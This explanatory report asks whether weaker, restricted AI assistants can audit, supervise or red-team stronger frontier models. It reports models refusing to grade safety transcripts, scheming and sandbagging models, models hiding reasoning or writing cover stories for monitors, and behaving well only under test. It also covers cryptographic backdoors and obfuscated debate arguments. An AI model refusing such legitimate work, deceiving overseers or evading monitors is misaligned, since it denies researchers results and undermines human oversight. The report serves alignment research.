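# Can a weaker, restricted AI assistant do alignment research on a stronger frontier model?

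## What a restricted assistant is, and what work on a stronger model involves

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and how to find out when they do not. AI models now do a good part of this work, including writing test scenarios, running experiments, grading answers and reading transcripts. In this report, the *assistant* is the model that does such work, and the *subject model* is the model it trains, attacks or examines. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. A *restricted assistant* is one that its developers keep weaker on purpose, either overall or only in certain dangerous skills. One proposal for keeping AI-run safety research safe is to have restricted assistants do the work on frontier models.

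The case for using AI in alignment research is mostly about speed. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, argues in his essay series "How do we solve the alignment problem?" that making very capable systems safe may take a huge amount of work in a short time, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. He wants an AI that can safely do alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. Doing this safely is hard because a model that capable might be *scheming*, that is, working covertly toward power of its own. It could then sabotage its research, hold back its best work ("sandbagging"), copy itself out of the lab's control or manipulate the people reading its results. Carlsmith grants in a footnote that, with enough time, it would make sense to get as far as possible using the labor people trust most. He mainly means human labor, but a weak and well-understood AI is a natural next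 candidate.

How weak the assistant would have to be depends on how far trusted models lag behind the most capable ones. Greenblatt's *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety* (May 2025) calls a model "trusted" if its developers are confident that it is not scheming against them. It argues that developers might fail to build trusted models much stronger than those of spring 2025, even as far stronger untrusted models appear. Greenblatt predicted that the best trusted models would be a lot more capable than those of 2025, but he found the pessimistic case plausible, especially if powerful AI arrives soon. He was defending research on weak models, not proposing restricted assistants. Still, if the researcher must be a trusted model, even the best one available may be much weaker than the model it studies.

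Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They told her that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the models reportedly hide their reasoning or write a cover story for whoever is monitoring it. The companies' replies dealt with their precautions. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

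Anthropic's own account from the summer is milder. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company described an unreleased "Model 2" as noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the previous generation's. Staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. So the strongest internal models already do a lab's everyday work, and a lab that used only restricted assistants for safety research would give up some capability.

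### Two ways of being weaker

The simple way to get a weak assistant is to use a smaller or older model. Such a model is worse at nearly everything, including planning, coding and catching errors, which also makes it less dangerous. The other way is to selectively reduce a capable model's undesired capabilities without harming the desired ones, which Rathi and Radford (2026) call "capability shaping" in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. *Position* (2026), which argues that controlling capabilities should be a goal separate from alignment, groups the methods by whether they act on the training data, the learning process, or the system around the finished model.

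Data filtering acts at the earliest stage, on the training data. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge but keep biology, with medicine standing in for skills that would be dangerous in a larger model. They removed individual tokens, the word fragments on which a language model trains, rather than whole documents. On medical text, their largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the equivalent figure was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. The separation was clean, but it was between two academic subjects in small models.

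A filtered model is fixed once training ends. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a more flexible method, GRAM, which adds a removable group of neurons for each sensitive field. Training on virology text, for example, updates only the virology group. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group after training removed the knowledge about as well as filtering did. With four fields, one training run gives 16 versions of the model, so a developer could in principle keep both the full version and a restricted assistant from the same run. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any production model, and it measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they performed real tasks.

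Unlearning tries to remove a skill after training, but it holds up badly. In Anthropic's tests, a small amount of further training restored the knowledge, and Rathi and Radford found token filtering ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method against that kind of attack. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, leaves the knowledge in place, and so do filters around the model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 uses such filters. Anthropic said at launch that Fable and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos. When a user sends Fable certain requests about cyberattacks, biology, chemistry or copying a model's abilities, Fable passes them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). This protects against a malicious user but does much less against a scheming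 assistant, because the model that holds the knowledge still does the rest of the work.

Refusals also get in the way of safety research, because the material is often designed to be alarming. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) first used Claude Sonnet 5 to score its test transcripts, but switched to a panel of three open models after a high rate of refusals. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Claude Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of 893 transcripts, mostly ones about weapons or cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined 9. Losing 14 percent of the ratings this way is worse than losing them at random, because the unrated transcripts are the ones a safety researcher most wants scored.

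Removing dangerous knowledge from an assistant can also make it worse at alignment research. A developer who fears that an assistant will break out of its environment would like to remove its knowledge of security, but without that knowledge the assistant will be poor at noticing when a subject model tries to break out. Carlsmith considers the worry that alignment research is unusually dangerous to automate because it draws on computer security, human psychology and game theory. He accepts that it touches more such topics than a narrow science does, but thinks the added risk is worth taking, partly because ordinary training on internet text exposes every frontier model to them anyway. Anthropic adds that some dangerous skills may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them.

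Most experiments in which a weak model works on a strong one pair a small or old model with a larger or newer one, so they test only general weakness. Their results are hard to apply to narrowed assistants. A narrowed assistant may reason as well as the stronger model it studies and fail only on tasks that require a skill it lacks. Results from small models therefore probably understate a narrowed assistant's ability on most tasks and could overstate it on a few.

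### Five kinds of work

Alignment work on a stronger model includes at least five jobs. The *capability gap* is the assistant's measured ability minus the subject's, so it is negative when the assistant is weaker. The gap may hinder some of these jobs more than others.

1. Supervising the subject's training. The assistant supplies the labels, ratings or rewards from which the subject model learns, so its mistakes become part of the lesson.
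2. Judging the subject's outputs. The assistant scores an answer, a proof or a program that already exists. Sometimes checking is far easier than producing, as when one multiplies two prime factors back together. Carlsmith expects experiments and formal proofs to be much easier to evaluate than conceptual arguments, where people can do little more than think about it.
3. Finding inputs that make the subject misbehave, or *red-teaming*. The assistant knows what bad behavior would look like and searches for a prompt that produces it. One success is enough, and the offending output is there to inspect.
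4. Investigating the subject for unknown traits. Here nobody tells the assistant what to look for. It has to think of the hypothesis as well as test it, and a clean report may mean a clean subject or a poor investigator.
5. Reading the subject's internals. The assistant works from *activations*, the numbers inside the network as it processes text, and tries to say what they represent.

### Roles and access in an automated audit

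In practice these jobs overlap, and automated audits combine three of them. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for such audits, in October 2025 and has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The nonprofit Meridian Labs now develops it. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes three roles. The *auditor* is an AI agent that designs a scenario and plays it out with the *subject* (called the "target" in Petri). The *judge* scores the transcript afterward.

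One of Petri's stock scenarios shows how much more information and control the auditor has than the subject. The auditor gets a short instruction to play a user at the start of a manic episode and see whether the subject will support the user's irrational plans. It writes the subject's system prompt, then a first message from someone who has been awake for two days and wants to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada. In other scenarios, it also invents software tools and fakes their results. If the subject urges caution, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try a softer request. The abandoned branch stays in the auditor's record of the conversation but not in the subject's. The judge then reads every branch and scores it from 1 to 10 on dozens of dimensions, citing messages as evidence. It also scores the audit, for instance on whether the scenario was realistic.

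The auditor and the judge are both assistants in the sense used here, but they need different abilities. The auditor has to be inventive and keep up a convincing fiction over many turns, while the judge has to read a long record accurately. A lab could restrict only one of them.

An assistant's access to the subject is separate from its ability. With *black-box* access, a researcher can send inputs to the subject and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. *White-box* access adds the activations, the gradients (which show how changes to the weights would alter the output) and the ability to train the model further. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe a "grey-box" level in between, which gives partial views such as the probabilities the model assigns to each next word.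 *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls black-box access typical of current third-party evaluations. A restricted assistant inside the developer could have far more access. Charnock and colleagues treat such access as a security risk even when humans have it, which is an argument for giving it only to a trusted assistant.

More access does not always produce a better audit. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 subject models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model as the auditor and then made ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, it named the behavior in 35.5 percent of runs. The best black-box tool, in which a helper model wrote many varied openings for the subject to continue as plain text, raised that to 58.0 percent. None of the white-box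 tools did as well overall, and one that pushed the subject's activations toward honesty lowered the rate to 22.3 percent.

### Which of the two has to be at the frontier

Discussions of AI-run safety research often conflate whether the subject must be a frontier model with whether the researcher must be one. Greenblatt's argument is mostly about the subject. To test a method for detecting misalignment, someone might train a subtle bad behavior into a model and check whether the method can distinguish the altered version from the original. The comparison is useless if the original was already misaligned, so the experiment needs a trusted subject, which may have to be a fairly weak model. He makes a similar point about sandbagging, which might appear as a suspicious plateau in a plot of ability against model size, provided the trend starts from trusted models. He also expects much automated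 research to be done on small models because computing power is scarce. In all of these cases, the researcher could be the most powerful AI in existence.

Practical guidance favors using a strong model as the researcher. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* recommends choosing the model to be audited based on what the user wants to learn, using the strongest available model as judge, and preferring an auditor that reasons well, since a weak auditor is "the most common cause of disappointing audits". The guide gives no measurements to support this. Anthropic also acknowledged when it released Petri that relying on current AI systems as auditors puts fundamental limits on the tests.

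Published pairings have to be read with both questions in mind. *Audit tools of the trade* sets GPT-5.6 Sol to audit DeepSeek V4 Flash, a smaller open model, so its result is informative about frontier auditors but tells us almost nothing about restricted ones. In *AuditBench*, the auditor was the small model of a recent family and the subjects were two older open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 14B, so the auditor may well have been more capable than its subjects. Weaker auditors do appear in ordinary use. For example, a sample script in Meridian's guide has Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit six models, including the larger Opus 4.6, with Opus 4.6 as the judge for all six. When Sonnet audits Opus, the auditor is weaker than the subject but the judge is the same model as the subject, so a success would not show that a restricted assistant could have run the whole audit.

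## Theoretical arguments about a weaker mind studying a stronger one

Two well-known arguments seem to imply that a weaker mind can never understand a stronger one, which would leave little point in testing restricted assistants. One is about chess, and the other comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Theorems from computer science support the opposite view, showing how a weak checker can get reliable answers from a powerful and possibly dishonest expert. The reasoning on both sides is mostly sound, and the disagreement is over how well the assumptions fit an assistant studying a stronger model.

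### Predicting a better player

Anyone who could predict the exact moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Ordinary players cannot play that well, so they cannot predict the moves. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, limits the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play. The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who stressed how hard it is to predict agents smarter than humans. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, credits the name to a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff.

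The argument is valid, but it applies only to predicting exact moves in advance and "without machine aid". An onlooker can still predict the result of the game, and the stronger the program, the surer they can be that it will win, even as each move becomes harder to guess. One reader of the Arbital entry objects that a person could work through Deep Blue's computation on paper and get the exact move, though very slowly. That seems right, and an assistant with a copy of the subject model can do the same at full speed by running the copy. So the principle does not prevent a weak assistant from learning what the subject does on any input the assistant can supply.

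The difficulty of predicting a stronger model's actions is a more serious problem for situations that nobody can reproduce in a lab, such as one in which the model really could take over the company's servers, because the assistant has to forecast what the model would do. An onlooker who can't predict Deep Blue's moves can still forecast the result of its games, knowing that it is trying to win. In alignment research, the stronger model's goal is in doubt, so the assistant is much less able to forecast outcomes this way.

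The researchers who developed the principle were considering a harder task than running experiments, in which an AI designs a more intelligent successor and must decide whether to trust it. If the designer could check in advance what the successor would do in every scenario, the successor would not be smarter, so the designer has to reason about it in general terms. Fallenstein and Soares studied agents that do this with formal proofs, though they thought real agents were unlikely to rely on proofs alone (abstract in MIRI's *New report*, 2015). A designer that uses proofs would like to argue that its own reasoning is sound, that the successor reasons the same way, and that the successor's reasoning is therefore sound too. In formal logic, this pattern of argument leads to contradictions, for reasons related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems. But the problem arises even when the successor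 is only as intelligent as the designer, so it is a reason to doubt proofs of trustworthiness in general rather than a special problem for weaker designers.

### Requisite variety

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) describes control as a game between a source of disturbances, D, and a regulator, R. D picks a row of a table, R sees the choice and picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. R's goal is to make the outcome vary as little as possible. Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column. If there are three columns, a given outcome can appear in at most three cells, so it can be the result for at most three of D's rows. If D has nine rows, R therefore cannot get below three different outcomes. With r rows and c columns, the number of outcomes is at least r/c. On a logarithmic scale, the outcome's variety is at least D's variety minus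 R's. Ashby summed this up as "only variety can destroy variety" and called it the *law of requisite variety*.

Ashby's law of requisite variety counts against a restricted assistant only if a more capable subject has more possible behaviors than the assistant has responses, and if studying the subject means controlling it in Ashby's sense. The first assumption is doubtful because variety is a count of distinguishable states and has little to do with intelligence. Even a small language model can write an enormous number of different texts.

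The second addition is wrong for most research. A regulator has to hold an outcome constant by responding to each disturbance, whereas a researcher has to produce a finding, and thousands of different outputs may support the same one. For example, to find out whether the stronger model flatters its users, an assistant only has to sort replies into flattering and not flattering, which doesn't require a separate response to each reply.

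Even for control, the law depends on the rule against repeated outcomes. Ashby relaxed this rule and showed that if each outcome may appear k times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes falls by a factor of k. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a later summary, calls this effect "buffering". Ashby's example is a tortoise's shell, which turns many kinds of blow into the same harmless result without the tortoise having to tell them apart. Switching off a subject model has the same effect, as long as the switch works. The law does constrain a monitor that must counter many kinds of attack as they happen, each with a different response. Ashby proved that a regulator's capacity as a communication channel limits how well it can regulate, so a monitor with time to read only a few of the subject's actions cannot tailor its response to the rest.

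### Checking an expert one does not trust

The case for the weaker assistant starts from the fact that some answers, such as the factors of a large number, are easier to check than to produce. Many true statements have no known quick check, but some of these can be checked through a conversation. In an *interactive proof*, a *verifier* with limited computing time questions a *prover* who has unlimited computing power and may be lying. In *Computational Complexity*, Arora and Barak (2007) require that the prover be able to prove true statements but not false ones. Interactive proofs allow a tiny chance of error.

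Mathew (2011) introduces the idea with a color-blind verifier and two apples, one red and one green. The prover says that the apples differ in color, which the verifier cannot see. The verifier holds the apples behind his back, keeping track of which is which, then brings one out at random and asks for its color. A prover who sees color is right every time. If the apples were the same color, the prover could only guess, and would get through 20 rounds about once in a million attempts.

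The same trick works for telling whether two graphs differ in structure, which can be hard for computers. A graph is a set of points with lines between them, and two graphs have the same structure if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. In the protocol in *lecture 16*, a set of University of Washington course notes, the verifier picks one of two graphs at random, scrambles the names of its points and asks the prover which graph it was. If the graphs are a chain of four points and a star in which one point is joined to the other three, anyone can tell, because only the star has a point with three lines. With thousands of points, the verifier may not know how to tell the graphs apart. But it did the scrambling, so it knows the right answer and can catch a bluffing prover without learning the prover's method.

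Shamir proved in 1992 that conversations of this general kind can settle every problem in a very large class called PSPACE, a result known as IP = PSPACE. The class contains every problem that a computer can solve, in any amount of time, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. "Polynomial time" puts the same limit on time, and is the usual standard for efficient computation. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is in PSPACE.

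Alignment research does not fit this theorem well. The statement being tested has to be mathematically precise, and "this model is scheming" is not. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that IP = PSPACE is false once a computation may consult a black box, so the theorem cannot be extended to vague concepts by using a black box to stand for human judgment. The prover also has to cooperate. A scheming model acting as the prover has almost no chance of fooling the verifier, but it can decline to give a proof, and then the verifier learns very little.

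Part of the result still holds for conclusions that stay the same even if a small share of the judgments behind them is wrong. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives protocols with a single prover for these cases, in which the verifier can spot-check the judgments. If a conclusion would hold despite errors in 1 percent of the judgments, the verifier needs to check on the order of a hundred of them, even if the full computation used a million. Spot checks are not enough when the conclusion depends on every judgment, and the paper cites a proof that no protocol works for all such computations. Chen, Kalai and Xi expect many real tasks to be robust to a small share of errors, or to become so if one asks several people the same question and takes the majority answer.

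### Debate

Another way around the problem is to add a second powerful model. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue before a human judge, each rewarded only for winning. A restricted assistant could replace the human as judge, and two copies of the subject model could be the debaters. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which perfect play gives the right answer. Chen and colleagues note that, unlike IP = PSPACE, this theorem still holds when the computation queries a black box.

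One of the paper's examples is counting primes, shown here with small numbers. There are six primes below 16, but Alice says there are seven. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two must add up to seven. She says there are four below 8, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, which is false. Bob challenges the second count. Alice then splits her three into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the second group. After two more rounds, Alice is left claiming that 15 is prime. The judge tests 15, finds that it is 3 times 5, and declares Bob the winner. The judge has done only a few additions and one test. A debate over the number of primes up to a trillion would take about 40 rounds.

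The judge in a debate can need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose the question comes down to a circuit of about a million logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate that she got wrong. The judge reads 23 bits, of which 20 identify the gate and three give its output and two inputs. So, at least in theory, the judge's reading time is not the main limit on debate.

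Bob's job is much harder. He has to find the wrong gate, or know the true count of primes in each half, and these theorems assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and said that whether this is true in any given setting was an empirical question. They also had doubts about the judge, because people may keep a false belief whatever the argument against it, and a sophisticated argument may use concepts that the judge lacks. The theorem implies that above some level of judging ability only the debaters' skill matters, but it does not establish what that level is for people or for AI judges, so researchers have had to study this by experiment.

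### Errors that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, which they call an *obfuscated argument*. To build one, the debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and that otherwise has about an even chance of being true. The debater argues for it, then repeats the process many times. Together the subclaims support the wrong answer, and a fair number of them are false, but the debater does not know which ones.

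They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. A quick test proves that it is not prime. The dishonest debater argues that it is, claiming that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but a debater who could always identify the false one would be able to factor the number. The honest debater can only say that there is an error somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound proof. The authors do not think this particular case would defeat debate, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They were more worried by their physics examples, because the honest arguments there were also long and also failed if a single step was wrong.

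Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge should trust only arguments small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to overturn them. This guarantee is much weaker than the PSPACE result, and it probably weakens further as the capability gap widens. An expert's reasons can be compact because they rest on concepts the judge lacks, and they become longer when the expert has to explain them in steps the judge can follow.

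Later protocols partly overcome these limits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed in 2023 that, under a protocol called *doubly-efficient debate*, an honest debater who works in polynomial time can beat a dishonest one who has unlimited computing power. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgments, however long the argument is. However, the debaters must be able to write out the full argument in steps that a careful human could check. This suits a long legal contract, where a person can read any one clause. It is less helpful when a model has good reason to believe something but cannot lay out the reason step by step.

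*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets the second debater, Bob, admit uncertainty. The first debater, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives each one a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and earns a reward that depends on how far off he was. Suppose one of four subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 25 percent chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is most likely true, so Bob is off by only a quarter. If she obfuscates again, his error in the next round is at most a sixteenth, so she earns little from an error she cannot find herself.

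An honest Bob can provably hold his own with computing power "comparable" to Alice's, but "comparable" is used loosely here. The bound on his effort grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so the factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. An honest Alice also needs a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion does not change much when the probabilities of its parts change a little. For example, if two-thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, a few bad studies will not reverse the majority. A long proof in which every step matters is not stable, so the protocol may reject it even when it is correct. Rejecting a correct argument is the safe way to fail, but the protocol still cannot tell a fragile honest argument from an obfuscated one. The main theorem has also had to be corrected, because an earlier version defined stability wrongly.

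In all of these protocols, a weak party judges arguments made by strong ones. The protocols offer no guarantee if a lab has a restricted assistant debate the subject directly, because the honest estimator needs more computing power than its opponent. Two copies of the subject would be evenly matched, but the lab would have to make them actually oppose each other. Chen and colleagues list the assumptions that may fail in practice: the debaters have the right incentives, their abilities are equal, and one of them is truthful. If the subject is scheming, both copies may have the same reason to hide it.

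### Backdoors that no efficient observer can detect

Even an assistant as capable as the model it studies would not solve every problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, describes a dishonest trainer who delivers a model that seems normal. Using a secret key, the trainer can slightly alter almost any input so that the model gives the answer the trainer wants.

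Their first construction works against an observer with black-box access. The model contains a hidden check for a digital signature and misbehaves only when the input carries a valid one. An observer without the key would have to forge a signature to find such an input. This assumes that unforgeable signature schemes exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. Someone who read the model's internals might notice the signature check, so they gave a second construction for certain simple networks. In this one, the trainer follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. Assuming that a particular mathematical problem is hard, no efficient observer can distinguish the result from a normally trained model, even with access to the weights and training data.

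"Efficient" here means any method that runs in polynomial time, so the result applies to strong assistants as well as weak ones and gives a lab little reason to prefer a stronger one. The result does not imply that ordinary misalignment is undetectable, because the backdoor must be planted deliberately, using a key, and the second construction covers networks far simpler than a language model. A model that misbehaves whenever it sees a chance to gain power has a trigger that a researcher might guess, and no cryptography protects it. The result matters most if an untrusted model has written or run the training code for its successor. In that case the lab would do better to control the training, including the source of the random numbers, than to inspect the finished model.

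### What a researcher has that a chess opponent lacks

A researcher who has a model's weights is in a much stronger position than a chess player facing Deep Blue, who sees each move once and has to answer before the clock runs out. The researcher can run the model many times, which removes some of the need to predict its behavior. If a model does something harmful in one of every thousand runs of a prompt, on average, no assistant could predict which run it will be, but 3,000 runs give a 95 percent chance of seeing the harm at least once. Vinge's principle is therefore largely not an obstacle in situations that a lab can stage, provided that the assistant can recognize the harm.

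Rewinding a conversation, as Petri's auditor does, makes it harder for the model being studied to evade questioning. Barnes and Christiano built a version of this into their debates to stop debaters from shifting the meaning of what they had said. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the judge's side saves a copy of that debater, which the opponent can question later. The copy does not know which part of the argument the debate has moved on to. A dishonest debater must therefore either settle every detail in advance, which gives the opponent a fixed argument to attack, or risk contradicting itself. They proposed this for AI debaters because human debaters can't be copied.

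Running many copies of the assistant helps with Ashby's limit. Two regulators with three moves each have nine joint moves, and a thousand monitors can read a thousand times as much as one. The gain is smaller for judgment because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and a majority vote among them removes only random errors, not shared ones.

Extra time helps an assistant that is slow but on the right track. It helps little against obfuscated arguments or cryptographic backdoors, where the difficulty can grow exponentially. If the assistant has to try every possible key, each extra bit in the key doubles the time it needs. Access to the weights does not help against the second backdoor construction, which Goldwasser and her coauthors designed to withstand an observer who has them. The assistant's time is also limited in practice. Carlsmith's case for automating alignment research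 assumes that a great deal of work has to happen quickly, and a weak assistant that needs a year to examine one model may finish after the lab has replaced that model.

The advantages also depend on the assistant asking a useful question. If the subject behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, an assistant that has not considered this possibility can repeat the same test a thousand times and record only good results.

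## Experiments in training a stronger model under a weaker one

When an assistant supervises a stronger model's training, someone else has usually chosen the questions, and the assistant only has to answer them. Researchers can therefore test this job with ordinary datasets. The standard experiment comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) asked how people could train models smarter than themselves. Developers shape a model's behavior largely by having people rate its answers, but people cannot reliably rate a million lines of complicated code. Burns and colleagues had no superhuman model to study, so they used a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman model. If a lab used a restricted assistant this way, the weaker model would be the actual supervisor rather than a substitute for a human.

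In the experiment, the researchers first fine-tune a small model (train it further on one task) using correct answers, then have it label new examples, making some mistakes. Next, they fine-tune a large model, the *student*, on those labels. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers, which gives a *ceiling* for how well the student could have done.

A student that learned exactly what it saw would repeat the small model's mistakes. But a large model has often picked up the relevant knowledge already, in its original training on text, and may need the labels only to find out which task it is supposed to do. *Weak-to-strong generalization* is what happens when the student ends up better than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues measure it by the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

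$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60 percent of test questions right, the student 75 percent and the ceiling model 80 percent. The student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.75. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

PGR is a ratio, so it becomes unreliable when the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling is small. If the supervisor scores 79 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent, a chance change of half a percentage point in the student's score moves the PGR by 0.5. Measuring PGR also requires correct answers, which a lab may not have for the tasks where it most needs an AI supervisor.

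### Language tasks, chess and human preferences

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. Almost every student model outperformed its supervisor, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the task.

The best results came from 22 language tasks, which included questions about ethics and common sense. Even the weakest supervisors gave a PGR above 0.2, and for the largest students PGR was often above 0.5. With the same supervisor, larger students recovered a larger share of the gap, so a more capable subject model was not a problem here, although a weaker supervisor was.

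The pattern was different on chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move. PGR was above 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size, and near zero with the smallest supervisors. With a fixed supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew.

The third task was *reward modeling*, predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Developers use such predictions to train the chatbot, so this task is the closest of the three to what a restricted assistant would do. It also had the worst results, with PGR usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2, even when the two models were fairly close in size.

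The capability gap therefore does not affect training in one consistent way. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger alignment gains from smaller gaps. For example, a student with 7 billion parameters improved more under a supervisor of the same size than under one with 1.5 billion. But the larger supervisor was also the better one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the gap.

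Bootstrapping was one of several methods Burns and colleagues tried to improve on plain training. The small model trains a slightly larger one, which then labels data for the next size up. Using two intermediate models helped on chess, especially for the largest students, but helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modeling. A lab that used bootstrapping would also lose some of the benefit of a trusted assistant, because after the first step the supervisor is a stronger model that the assistant has trained.

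A second method rewards the student for confidence in its own answer, even when that answer contradicts the label. On the language tasks, this raised the median PGR for the widest gap between supervisor and student from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Trained this way by a GPT-2-level supervisor, GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5. When the gap was small, the method sometimes made results slightly worse.

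For reward modeling, first training the student to predict the text of the chats, without using people's ratings, raised the PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2. None of the methods worked on all three tasks.

### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

Training the student on weak labels teaches it to imitate the supervisor. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, plain training should produce a perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. The students in their experiments already imitated their supervisors in part, agreeing with them more often than the supervisors were right. For instance, if a supervisor is right 70 percent of the time and the student agrees with it 85 percent of the time, the two must share a wrong answer on at least 15 percent of the questions.

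When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the dataset. On the language tasks, stopping training when true accuracy peaked gave a PGR 0.15 higher than training to the end. Finding that peak requires correct answers, so Burns and colleagues do not count this as a usable method. A lab that could get correct answers for a modest sample of questions could still use it.

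Later theory suggests that the decline is not limited to OpenAI's models. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyzed a simple two-layer network and found that, with plenty of data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training but can get worse if training continues. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) stresses that an intermediate number of labeled examples works best, and cites a large study of language models in which adding examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage. A small assistant can label data cheaply, but past some point extra labels harm the student.

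Encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, even though all were trained to copy it. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model may find a small model's mistakes hard to reproduce. In their initial tests with artificial errors, students did better when the errors were harder to imitate. They warn that this may not last, because future models will be very good at predicting what humans say and could easily learn human errors. The same might happen with an AI supervisor if the subject model's training data contains a lot of text by older models.

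### How far the weak model limits the student

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put limits on how far the student's error can differ from the supervisor's. Let *E* be a model's error, *D* the disagreement between student and supervisor, and *C* a constant. Then

$$E_{\text{weak}} - C\sqrt{D} \;\le\; E_{\text{student}} \;\le\; E_{\text{weak}} + C\sqrt{D}$$

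A student that never disagrees with its supervisor makes exactly the same errors. It has to disagree to do much better, but training on the supervisor's labels reduces disagreement. Yao and colleagues conclude that the training objective itself probably limits the gain, and that the surest way to improve the student is to use a more accurate supervisor.

They prove a similar result for *calibration*, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 80 percent of the time when it is 80 percent sure. If the supervisor is badly calibrated and the student imitates it closely, the student will be badly calibrated too. So if an assistant supplies probabilities rather than yes-or-no labels, the subject can learn the assistant's overconfidence along with its answers.

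These bounds are only tight when the student imitates the supervisor almost perfectly. GPT-2-Base, one of the supervisors in the experiments, had a calibration error of 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if its student disagreed with it very little (*D* = 0.01), the student's calibration error could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.14 under the theorem. So the bounds explain why imitation is a problem, but they do not rule out a large improvement by a student that disagrees with its supervisor where the supervisor is wrong.

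The experiments used small models and a dataset about harmless replies. Students did better under more accurate supervisors, as the theory suggests. With longer training, the students' accuracy moved toward that of their supervisors, and GPT-2-XL fell below the 90.95 percent accuracy of its much smaller supervisor, GPT-2-Base.

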